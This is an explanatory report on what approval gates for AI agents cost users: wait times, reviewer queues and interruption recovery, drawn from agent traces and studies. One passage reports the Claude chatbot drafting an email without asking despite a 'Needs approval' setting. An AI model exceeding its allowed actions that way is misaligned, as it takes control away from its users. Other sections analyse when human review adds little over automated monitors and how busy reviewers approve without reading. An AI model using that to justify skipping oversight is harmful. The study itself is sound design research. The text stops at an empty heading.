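# What Users Lose When AI Agents Pause for Approval

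## What an approval gate is and who pays for it

An approval gate is a point where an AI agent waits for a person to allow or refuse its next action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) with other software so that it can call and run external tools. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and a shopping agent fills a basket and pays. Some of these actions are hard to undo, and the gate lets a person stop them before they happen.

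Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe how an approval gate is usually built. Software checks each proposed action against rules that forbid it outright, then against rules that let it run, and sends whatever is left to a person. How the gate treats an action depends on whether anyone could reverse it and how much damage it would do. The review threshold is the level of risk above which an action goes to a person. A low threshold sends people so many requests that they approve by reflex, while a high one lets irreversible damage happen without review.

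Every stop also costs the user something, even when the answer is an easy yes. The general word for these losses is friction.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a failing test, then starts writing an email. Under the defaults described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it has no network access. Four minutes later, Codex needs to download a library, so it stops and asks for approval.

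The response wait runs from the request to the person's answer, including any time when the person is away or busy. The delay cost is what the user loses because the task finishes later. The developer may lose nothing if they weren't going to look at the result until after lunch, or a great deal if a release depends on the fix. If the agent has other work, it can sometimes do that during the wait, so that little time is lost.

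Next the developer has to notice the request, either by watching for it or by putting up with a notification. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that users of the company's coding agent cannot start a large task and walk away if they must approve every command. The developer then has to switch from the email back to the agent's window. The interruption cost is the time and errors that result from leaving other work and later picking it up again. Some of this comes after the developer answers, when the agent is already running again and the developer is trying to remember what the email was about.

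Reading a permission request and deciding on it takes attention time, and the amount varies because a request can call for real judgment. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants weighed the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and the environment it was running in. They could judge what they saw on the screen fairly well, but were much less sure what the agent was doing that the screen didn't show.

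In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) separate these losses in a mathematical model of agents that question one busy person. The agents ask for missing information rather than permission, but both kinds of request compete for the person's attention. The model applies one penalty for notifying the person, another for the time spent answering, and a third for every period in which the task stays unfinished. The notification penalty applies even if the agent withdraws the question before anyone reads it.

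Users can also give up on the task or the tool (abandonment). Over many requests, they pay less attention to prompts that look like earlier ones (habituation) or change their settings to stop the prompts (a workaround).

### The person who answers and the person who waits

The developer in the example is both user and reviewer, so the same person deals with all the friction and suffers if the command is a bad one. That person can at least weigh the friction against the risk. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners do this, looking harder when the task matters and less hard when they are short of time or trust the agent.

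Often, though, the user waits for someone else to approve the action. A manager may have to release a payment that an employee's agent prepared, or a compliance team may have to clear a message before it goes to a client. Wang, Liu and Wang give a real case from OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staffing is tight. In these arrangements, the reviewer is interrupted and spends time reviewing, while the user waits. The reviewer may never find out how long the user waited or what the delay spoiled. A company that raises its threshold when staff are busy saves reviewers' time, and it can do this without anyone measuring the customer's time.

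In an intermediate arrangement, developers answer the prompts but an administrator decides how many they see. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, an administrator can switch off an entire organization's automatic review, in which a model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Sessions that would have used it then start in a mode that stops to ask for approval.

When one person reviews requests from several agents, each request can also delay the other agents' tasks, which is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues give the example of two Codex agents working for the same person. One is writing a sales report and needs to know which time zone to use for a business day. The other is programming a checkout page and needs to know if customers may use a coupon on top of a loyalty discount. Neither agent is working in the meantime, so whichever question the person answers first,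 the other task waits longer. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each task separately always gives the best order for answering. The same holds for a compliance team with a queue of requests, except that the waiting tasks belong to different users.

### Gates in current products

The most familiar gate requires the user to approve individual actions. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Consumer products use this kind of gate too. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets the company's Dots agents buy things for a user, with a Face ID check for each purchase, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, November 2026).

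Other gates cover a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal, but it normally can't make edits until the user accepts the plan. The user has more to read at once, but reads it early, with the task still in mind. When users accept the plan, they also choose whether to review each later edit themselves or leave the edits to automatic review.

Codex puts its approval gate at the edge of a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around what the agent can access. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and requests approval for actions that would cross the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have stopped for the user under manual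 approval. When a second agent reviewed those 720, only three stopped for the user. The ratios depend on the work and on how restrictive the sandbox is, so 7% is not a general rate, but they suggest how much the form of a gate can change the number of stops.

Products also differ in what they show the user and how the user can respond. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that some prompts offer only a choice between allow and deny, while others let the user edit the action, attach a comment or make the permission permanent. Most prompts show a raw command on a single line. The fullest displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of a changed file, appear at the less common gates.

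That paper is also one of two 2026 surveys that show how common gates are. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons as of April. Of the 21 products, 15 had approval during a run, 16 had preset limits on folders, tools or networks, and 14 had written rules. Only five of the 59 papers proposed a mechanism for approval during a run.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems, nearly all from research papers, and tested five commercial agents by hand in May and June. Four of the five agents (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat mode) asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant it in advance. Only three of the 21 systems relied on the user to judge actions as they came up. That count understates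 the number with approval gates, because it excludes systems in which software detects a violation and then asks the user, and those also pause for a person. Even so, the two surveys suggest that approval gates are standard in commercial products but appear in only a minority of research systems.

A count of features doesn't show how often users meet a gate. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", and they reproduced the behavior at least three times. Products have also changed since the spring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced automatic review as the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans from August 14, and newer versions extend it to interactive sessions on every plan. The survey by Wang and colleagues fairly described the market when it said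 that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe, but this is no longer true of routine commands in Claude Code. Claude Code still returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex still sends its requests to the user unless someone changes the setting.

### When a question is worth asking

Whether an agent ought to stop comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it runs, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *K* the cost of asking. Without a gate the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, plus *K*. The gate is therefore worth having when

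*p* × *L* × *c* > *K*.

Wang, Liu and Wang trace this reasoning to Horvitz (1999), who argued for using decision theory to decide when software should act and when it should engage its user. *K* has to include the harmless actions that a reviewer refuses by mistake.

People tend to leave out *c* or tacitly assume that it equals one. Suppose one command in a thousand would do $10,000 of damage, and a developer's time costs a dollar a minute. With a perfect reviewer (*c* = 1), the gate saves $10 per request on average, equal to ten minutes of the developer's time. But in an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, the gate saves $1.36 per request, equal to about 80 seconds of the developer's time.

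A human check is worth even less if automatic review has already passed the command. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it let through. By those numbers, adding a human check to the automatic one saves about six cents, or about three seconds of the developer's time. These figures probably understate the value of human review. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and the company that ran the comparison sells the automatic reviewer. A person may also catch a harmless command that is the wrong step, which the reviewer isn't meant to block.

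Whether an agent should ask depends just as much on the cost of the question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a human one question. The human's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. If the diagnosis has probability *q* of being right, the expected cost is 11 − 10*q* for acting and 6 − 1.5*q* for asking. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask (5.4 against 7.0), and one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8). These figures assume that the question itself costs 3, which means the robot should ask when its accuracy is below 59%. If everything else stays the same, that cutoff rises to 82% when the question costs 1 and falls to 24% when it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask.

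So a review threshold is only as good as the estimate of *K* used to set it, and few estimates exist. Trębacz and colleagues describe "large productivity costs" when agents stop every few minutes for permission, but don't quantify them. The following sections examine what users lose to these pauses.

*K* can be negative, because a question at the right moment can spare the user an hour of work in the wrong direction. Users seem to treat some gates as a chance to steer the agent. In Anthropic's data, they reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of plans. Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily save time, since the user still has to explain what was wrong with it. But in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that Salerno and colleagues summarize, the 48 participants preferred checkpoints inside a task to a single confirmation at the end. An early check is worth having if it saves more rework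 than it takes in waiting and attention, even if the agent never does anything dangerous.

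## How long an agent waits for an answer

Agent logs rarely record both when an approval request appeared and when someone answered it, so most evidence on how long agents wait is indirect. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from coding-agent logs at the University of Washington. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released the first version in *TraceLab*, using logs from their own daily work with Claude Code and Codex. The current version, on the SyFI TraceLab website, covers 52 users and 8,058 sessions from September 2025 to July 2026. It includes the timing of every step but not the text of messages and commands.

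### Pauses around a command

For most tool calls (single uses of a tool), Codex logs record both the time from the model's call to the return of the result and the time the tool spent working. The difference between them includes any wait for approval.

SyFI TraceLab records both total time and execution time for 338,000 Codex calls. The calls took 598.6 hours in all, of which 129.7 hours (about 22%) fell outside execution. The median gap between the two times was 0.16 seconds, too short for anyone to have read a request, and the 99th percentile was 10.2 seconds. The longest 10% of gaps account for roughly 110 or more of the 129.7 hours, because the other 90% each lasted 0.31 seconds or less and add up to at most about 19 hours.

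The 129.7 hours are an upper bound on the time these calls spent waiting for approval. They also include any automatic review and the time Codex needs to start a shell, schedule the call and pass the output back. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals, by a person or by software, explain the longest gaps for shell commands, but the released data contain no approval events that could confirm this. A person's decision may not explain every long gap, because the tool with the highest 99th-percentile gap, 30 seconds, types into a running program or waits for it to finish, which usually requires no new approval.

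Even if approvals accounted for all 129.7 hours, the total would be about five hours per Codex user over ten months. We can't work out how long a typical request waited from this total, because nobody knows how many of the calls stopped for a person. If approvals did account for all the time, the mean wait was a little over two minutes if 1% of calls stopped, or 23 minutes if only 0.1% did.

The bound also applies only to calls with both timings, which are 77% of the Codex calls in the data. A command that the user refuses never runs, so refused requests may well be among the missing ones. A user who has switched the prompts off adds thousands of calls without adding any waiting time.

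### Plans and questions

For Claude Code, the traces come closer to measuring the wait directly. When the agent has finished a plan, it submits the plan for approval through a tool called ExitPlanMode, which returns only when the user responds. SyFI TraceLab counts 672 of these calls, lasting about 239 hours in total. The calls averaged 21 minutes each, compared with 3.7 minutes for a request, measured from the user's message to the agent's final response.

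Claude Code can also ask the user a question in the middle of a task with a tool called AskUserQuestion, and calls to this tool took about 664 hours in total. The website doesn't list the number of calls, but if they made up 0.6% of Claude Code's calls, as in the first version of the data, the mean wait for an answer was about 22 minutes, close to the figure for plans. Plans and questions together took more than a third of the total time of Claude Code's tool calls, though they were less than 1% of the calls.

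Individual waits vary widely around these averages. SyFI TraceLab reports that most questions take seconds to minutes to answer, so a few very long waits must be pulling the mean up. It also reports that both tools end in errors far more often than the common ones do. Some of those errors may be rejected plans. A plan also takes longer to read than a single command, so 21 minutes is a poor estimate for an ordinary permission prompt.

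### How long users stay away

The traces also record the gap before each new message from the user. According to SyFI TraceLab, the median gap is about 86 seconds, the 90th percentile about 15 minutes and the 99th about 11 hours. The longest gap was 31 days, after which the user resumed the session.

These waits differ from approval waits because the agent has usually finished its work and nothing is blocked. The user may be reading or testing the result, deciding what to ask for next, or doing something else because the agent has already delivered what they needed.

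These gaps do provide some evidence about absence, because approval requests go to the same people during the same working days, and a developer who has gone home can't answer either kind of message. The mean gap is 39.5 minutes, almost thirty times the median. Only about one gap in twenty lasts more than an hour, but those gaps account for about 90% of the idle time. When SyFI TraceLab caps each gap at one hour, the human share of session time drops from 91.6% to 64.3%.

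Approval waits could be shorter than these gaps, because a notification that work has stopped gives the user a reason to come back, which a finished task may not. They could also be longer, because an approval request comes in the middle of a task, when the user has less reason to be looking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% reported that they watched agent output and intervened when needed. The other 43% didn't report doing so. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how much of their working time developers spent watching.

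A long pause also makes the agent's next step more expensive. The model needs the whole conversation so far at every step, so providers keep the processed text in a prompt cache. Reading from the cache costs about a tenth as much as processing the text again, but the cache expires if it isn't used. Zhu and colleagues found that some steps start to miss the cache after five idle minutes, and almost all miss it after an hour. The estimate on SyFI TraceLab puts the effective expiry time at about eight minutes.

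At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) costs 10 cents to read from the cache and $1.25 to process and store again. A user who comes back from lunch to approve one command therefore adds $1.15 to the bill. If a developer's time costs a dollar a minute, that equals more than a minute of it, probably longer than the user took to read the command.

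Over the whole dataset, SyFI TraceLab estimates that pauses before user messages added at most $14,333 to a bill of $90,888, or 15.8%. The estimate excludes approval waits because they fall inside a tool call. Approval waits seem to have outlasted the cache much less often than pauses before user messages. SyFI TraceLab reports a cache hit rate of 97.8% after a tool result and 83.2% after a user message.

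### An example of absence

Suppose a user is present for 90% of approval requests and answers those in 8 seconds. The other 10% arrive while the user is away, and they wait 40 minutes on average. The mean wait is then

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2,400 ≈ 247 seconds.

User absence accounts for 240 of those seconds, or 97%. The median wait is only 8 seconds, so anyone who timed a few typical answers would conclude that the gate causes almost no delay. A phone notification that cut the average wait for an absent user from 40 minutes to 10 would take three minutes off the mean, while a clearer prompt that halved the answering time would take off less than four seconds.

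The numbers are invented, though 40 minutes is close to the mean gap in the traces. The traces can't show the most important number, the chance that the user is away when a request arrives.

The chance of hitting an absence grows with the number of gates in a task. If each request independently has a 10% chance of finding the user away, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

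If each approval request has an independent 10% chance of arriving while the user is away, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five requests and 88% with twenty. Independence is a strong assumption, because people leave and return in blocks of time. If ten requests arrive within two minutes, a user who answers the first will probably still be there for the tenth, so the chance stays near 10%. If they are spread over a working day, it is closer to 65%. An agent also stops at its first unanswered request, so only one of its requests can arrive during a single lunch break.

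Long absences raise the average wait out of proportion to their number. Suppose nine absences in ten last 10 minutes and the tenth lasts 8 hours. The average absence is 57 minutes, but a request that arrives at a random moment while the user is away waits about 203 minutes on average, because the long absences make up 84% of the time away. In general, the average wait is E[*A*²] / (2 × E[*A*]), where *A* is the length of an absence and E stands for the average. Long absences count for more because their length is squared. The worst case is probably familiar to users who start a big task as they leave the office and find the next morning that the agent stopped at 6:10 p.m. to ask about a folder.

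When a user doesn't answer an approval request, the harness (the program that runs an agent's model and tools) can refuse the action after a time limit, remind the user, or keep waiting. Joshi (2026) tested five harnesses on this point in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, and four waited without limit. A refusal lets the agent try another route or finish the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, but it can also make the task fail when the user would gladly have approved the action.

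Whether a 40-minute wait matters depends on the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) includes 20 detailed case studies of deployed agents, only five of which needed to respond in real time. Seven involved human review with relaxed timing, and some deployments collected requests and ran them hourly or overnight. An agent that does in minutes what used to take a person days still saves a lot of time after a long wait, but a voice agent has to respond while the customer is on the line.

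Any organization that runs approval gates could replace the invented numbers with its own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency among the evidence that human approval is working. For agents that hand control to a person only in certain situations, it measures the time until someone acknowledges the handoff separately from the time until that person is in competent control. The same split would work for approval gates. The time to acknowledgment would mostly reflect absence, and the rest would be attention time. Faster approval isn't always better, because a reviewer who approves every payment within a second of seeing it has probably not read any of them.

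### When the reviewer is busy

A request can also wait because the reviewer is dealing with someone else's. If one person reviews requests from many users, the requests form a queue, and its average length depends mostly on how much spare time the reviewer has. For a single reviewer and requests that arrive at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before a review begins:

*W* = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *V*) / 2 × *S*

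Here *S* is the average time for one review, and *ρ* (rho) is utilization, the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. *V* measures how much review times vary, calculated as their variance divided by the square of their mean.

If review lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, *V* is 1 and the middle term drops out. For reviews that average 2 minutes, the mean wait is then 2 minutes at 50% utilization, 8 minutes at 80% and 18 minutes at 90%. The table also includes two other patterns of review length with the same average.

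| Requests per hour | Utilization | Every review takes 2 min | Exponential, mean 2 min | 95% take 1 min, 5% take 21 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 min | 2 min | 6 min |
| 24 | 80% | 4 min | 8 min | 23 min |
| 27 | 90% | 9 min | 18 min | 52 min |

Increasing requests from 24 to 27 an hour, a rise of one eighth, more than doubles the wait. Planners can easily miss this because a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time seems to have room for a few more agents. The last column is perhaps the most realistic for approvals, since most requests are routine and an occasional one needs a phone call. At 80% utilization, users in that case wait almost three times as long as in the exponential case, even though the reviewer does the same amount of work.

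Real waits can be longer or shorter than the formula predicts. Requests often come in bursts, for instance when a whole team starts its agents at nine in the morning, and bursts lengthen the wait. But a paused agent sends no further requests until it gets its answer, which keeps a small group's queue from growing without limit. The formula also leaves out times when the reviewer is unavailable. A reviewer with other duties who spends only 20% of the day on approvals may be as hard to reach as one who is 90% busy. Wang and colleagues model a similar case, a developer running many agents.

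### Why a busy reviewer checks less

A long queue gives a reviewer a reason to check fewer outputs, even without any lapse of attention. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive this from a model in which people review AI-generated work. Let *π* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that an output contains an error, and *L* the loss if the error gets through. Checking for a time *r* lowers the remaining probability to *π* × e^(−*κr*), where *κ* (kappa) reflects how quickly the reviewer finds errors. Every unit of checking also delays the rest of the queue, at a cost *θ* (theta). The total cost of handling one output is therefore

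*θr* + *L* × *π* × e^(−*κr*).

The first moments of checking remove expected loss at a rate of *κ* × *L* × *π*. If that is less than *θ*, checking costs more than it saves from the very start, and the best choice is to let the output pass. The reviewer should check only when *π* exceeds

*π*\* = *θ* / (*κ* × *L*).

As the queue grows, *θ* rises, and so does the threshold. Outputs still above the threshold also get less checking time. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, risky outputs become more common, which adds review work and congestion and raises the threshold from an error probability of about 11% to 33%. The best checking time for an output with a 50% chance of being wrong then falls by almost three quarters.

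In an approval gate, the reviewer usually can't let a request pass without an answer. A reviewer who wanted to skip the lower-risk requests would click "approve" without reading them, and the log would show a human approval each time. An organization can instead let these requests through without review by raising its review threshold when staff are short, as OpenTable can. This is better in at least one respect, because the organization knows which actions nobody looked at.

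Checking less doesn't always shorten the queue, because in the model, errors that escape can come back to the same team as extra work. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual tasks that take an hour on average with AI-assisted tasks that average 51 minutes, where 15% of the outputs contain an error that gets past review and needs repair. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for the manual tasks and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted ones. The average AI-assisted task is shorter, but an occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. The AI-assisted tasks have the shorter wait only when tasks arrive faster than about three every four hours.

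These results come from a model with illustrative parameters. The model shows that checking less can be a sensible response to congestion, but it does not estimate how often real reviewers do this.

### What software teams know about waiting for approval

Software developers waited for each other's approval long before they had agents, and researchers have measured some of those waits. In code review, a second developer reads a change before it joins the shared code. Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices*, found median times to approval of roughly 15 to 20 hours in projects at Microsoft and AMD and in Google's Chrome OS. Across Google, the median for the entire process was under four hours, according to *Modern Code Review* by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), and developers typically received the first comments on small changes in less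 than an hour.

Those waits must come mostly from reviewers being busy with their own work, in meetings or asleep, rather than from a queue of reviews. Developers at Google spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing, about 7% of a 40-hour week, and at that utilization the queueing formula predicts hardly any wait. The cause is the same as in the absence example, except that colleagues are unavailable instead of the user.

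Approval by people outside the team seems to be slower still. *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws on several years of surveys by the research group DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment). Teams that needed a manager or change board to approve changes to live systems took longer to deliver them, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. External approval was unrelated to the share of changes that failed. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process did better on delivery overall. In its 2019 report, DORA found that organizations with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no evidence that these processes were associated with fewer failures.

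External approval plausibly causes delay, because a change can't ship until the approval arrives. But the surveys can't show how much of the difference in speed is due to approval, since banks and hospitals may have both change boards and old systems that are slow to update for other reasons.

The lack of a safety benefit in the surveys is much harder to interpret. Organizations often introduce approval boards after something has gone badly wrong, so the teams with boards may have started out with riskier systems. If the boards then brought those teams' failure rate down to the average, a survey would find no relationship between boards and failures, even though the boards worked. Respondents were also describing their own organizations, and some will have had strong opinions about approval boards. The surveys do rule out a benefit large enough to show up despite these problems.

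In *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022), Shan, Sukhdeo and colleagues describe a bot at Meta that reminded reviewers about code changes that had seen no activity for 24 hours. In a randomized trial with more than 30,000 engineers, the reminders cut the time to a reviewer's first action by 9.9% and the total time in review by 6.8%. So part of the wait came from reviewers who could have answered sooner, though most of the wait remained. An agent's request to approve a single command is quicker to answer than a code review, and an earlier reminder might shorten that wait more, but only if it reaches someone who can reply.

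## What an interruption costs after the answer is given

The developer who stopped writing an email to approve Codex's download may have needed only eight seconds to read and answer the request. The agent's log records the quick answer but not the time the developer then spent finding the email again and remembering how the half-written sentence was going to end.

Resumption lag is the time a person needs to collect their thoughts on returning to a task. According to Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, experimenters usually measure it from the moment they tell someone to resume until the first physical response, such as a mouse click. The lag is shorter if the person had just finished a subtask, because there is less to recall. On-screen reminders also shorten it, even trivial ones. In one experiment the paper describes, people took longer to resume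 when the mouse cursor had moved from the last button they clicked to a corner of the screen. A permission prompt that covers the user's work hides such reminders.

### Seconds in the laboratory

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested something close to an approval request. Their 50 participants did tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a short passage. Occasionally a window covered the task, and they had to pick a title for a news summary or read about a stock and decide whether to trade it. The window appeared in the middle of a task for half the participants and between tasks for the other half. The first report on this experiment, by Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001), starts with the case of an automating application that interrupts a user to get input it needs.

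In Bailey and Konstan's study, people in the mid-task group took 29 seconds to finish a task without an interruption and about 33 seconds with one, not counting the time spent on the interruption itself. Interruptions added seven and a half seconds to mental addition but only one second to filling in a registration form. The researchers detected no slowdown when the interruption came between tasks.

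The mid-task group also made twice as many errors, about two in every ten tasks instead of one. The errors were no more common in interrupted tasks than in the others, so the interruptions don't seem to have caused them directly. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expected an interruption reserved some attention for it. If so, a user who knows that an agent may interrupt at any moment works a little worse even when it doesn't.

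Four seconds is not much, but someone doing a half-minute task has little to remember. A programmer tracing a bug through several files has far more to recall after an interruption.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people work faster when they are repeatedly interrupted. In the experiment, 48 people, mostly German students, played a personnel manager answering batches of 12 emails. During two of the three batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question. Excluding the time spent on the questions, a batch took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and about 20.5 minutes with them. The number of errors stayed the same. Participants wrote slightly shorter emails when interrupted, which probably explains only part of the time saved. They also rated their stress at about 9.3 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 for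 the uninterrupted batch, and reported more frustration and effort. In contrast, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (Marsh, 2010) reported that interruptions lengthened task times and had no effect on stress.

The first two experiments may conflict less than they appear to. Mark and colleagues timed whole batches, and they accept that people may lose time just after an interruption and then make it up by hurrying. Bailey and Konstan timed each short task separately, so they could see the loss. Their mid-task group was no slower overall than the group interrupted between tasks. They attribute this to large differences in speed between individuals, but it's also what one would expect if people were catching up. A user may therefore be able to answer some approval requests without getting less done, but the day would be more tiring. It's unclear whether people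 can keep hurrying for longer, because the students did so for only about 20 minutes per batch.

### Minutes in the office

Recovery looks much slower in logs of ordinary work. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) recorded 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people at Microsoft, including every email and chat alert. People who responded to an alert immediately, within about two seconds, then spent an average of eight to ten minutes away before going back to any of the windows they had left. They took another 11 to 17 minutes to resume work, which Iqbal and Horvitz defined as spending more than 15 seconds in an application they had left. After 27% of alerts, this last stage lasted more than two hours.

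Once people had stopped their task, they spent most of their time away from it on other things. They opened email messages at about seven times their usual rate, and many moved on to other applications. An approval prompt in a terminal window comes with fewer distractions than an inbox does. But a request sent by email or chat appears alongside the user's other messages, so the choice of channel may matter more than the wording of the request.

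Not all of these minutes are lost, since some of the other work was probably worth doing. The study also has no comparison period without alerts, and everyone Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they broke off to check email even without an alert.

Parnin and Rugaber studied recordings of about 10,000 programming sessions by 85 programmers. They measured "edit lag", the time between returning to a programming task and making the first edit. Programmers made an edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained any editing, and in about 30% they took more than half an hour. Even when they continued in the same piece of code as before, they started within a minute only about a third of the time. Many first looked through several other parts of the program.

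In this data, a new session begins after any break of at least 15 minutes, including a night's sleep. Some of the lag is reading or debugging that the programmer would have had to do anyway. The figures are therefore weak evidence about a user who approves a command in eight seconds and goes straight back, though they do suggest what the user could lose if the request leads to a longer break. Restoring the lost context helps. In a laboratory study by Parnin and DeLine, programmers who had an automatic record of their recent work were twice as successful at completing interrupted tasks as those who had only their own notes.

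### Where the 23 minutes come from

A common claim is that people need 23 minutes to recover from any interruption. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, which points readers to a Forbes article, states, for example, that it takes "over 23 minutes to fully regain focus" on the original task. The number comes from Gloria Mark's observations of office workers. It does not appear in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, which reports the email experiment.

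*The Challenges of Multitasking*, a set of slides by Mark (2008), describes a study in which observers followed 36 people for about three days each and timed everything they did. People resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. Mark gave the same figures in an interview with Gallup. *No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), an earlier analysis of 24 people, reports an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, with a standard deviation of almost 55 minutes. With a spread that wide, a few very long gaps must be pulling the average up.

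The observers timed how long people stayed away from a project, which included the interruption itself and everything else they did before coming back. On average, people worked on 1.92 other projects in between. They typically spent about ten and a half minutes on a project before switching, so two such stretches would account for roughly 20 of the 23 minutes, leaving very little that could be time spent regaining focus.

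If the popular version applied to approval requests, a developer who answered 20 in a day would lose almost eight hours, which is absurd. Mark told Gallup that the team also redid one of its calculations without interruptions of two minutes or less. The team called these "non-significant" because people should be able to get back to what they were doing after such a short break. Most approvals of a single command would probably be that short.

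### The user who watches and the user who leaves

A user who is following the agent's work has no other task to resume. The prompt concerns something they are already thinking about, and once they answer, they go on watching.

Before answering, a user who has turned to other work has to work out what the agent is doing, and afterwards they have to find their place in their own work again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the first problem as a loss of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The paper argues that agents make people passive for long stretches and then require them to be fully alert at particular moments, which people handle badly.

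Recent studies show that many users leave while they wait. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) logged what 16 people did while an agent built a small web application or generated a video for them. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits. In separate interviews, daily users of agents complained that staying felt like a waste of time, but that when they left, they often stayed away longer than they had intended.

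Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 people run three tasks at once with an agent that operates a web browser. Eight wanted to do other things while it worked, largely because it was slow. Coming back was awkward because they had to read a long, repetitive record to find out what had happened. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes the same difficulty for developers who run several coding agents, who must also decide which agent to deal with first. Most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

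None of these studies isolates the effect of approval requests. Pu and colleagues logged waits of every kind, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used an agent that asks for approval but didn't measure how long people took to return to other work afterwards. The table therefore estimates the time lost to one request from separate sources. The two seconds for switching come from Iqbal and Horvitz, the five seconds for resuming are close to what Bailey and Konstan measured, and the other numbers are invented.

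| Step | User who is watching | User doing other work |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the agent | 0 s | 2 s |
| Work out what the agent is doing | 0 s | 20 s |
| Read the request and decide | 8 s | 8 s |
| Resume the other work | 0 s | 5 s |
| Drift into something else (a 10% chance of losing 5 minutes) | 0 s | 30 s |
| Total | 8 s | 65 s |

The second user loses about eight times as much time for the same click. Nearly half of that time comes from the small chance of drifting, so the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on our guess at that chance. If the chance were 2%, the total would be 41 seconds.

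But watching takes time too. If the agent works for four minutes between requests, the user who watches loses 248 seconds per request, and the user who leaves loses 65. On these numbers, leaving is better whenever the agent runs for more than 57 seconds before its next request. At the median wait that Pu and colleagues recorded, leaving saves only 19 seconds, which fits their participants' feeling that neither choice was good. The comparison also slightly undervalues watching, because people who watch sometimes catch mistakes. One person Pu and colleagues interviewed stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder.

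A user running three agents that each stop every four minutes would get up to 45 requests an hour. At 65 seconds each, those would take about 49 minutes, leaving only about 15 seconds between requests. In practice there would be somewhat fewer requests, since each agent pauses until it gets an answer, but the user would still mostly be answering agents. They would have less work of their own to resume, although they would have to recall a different agent's task each time.

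### When an interruption does little harm

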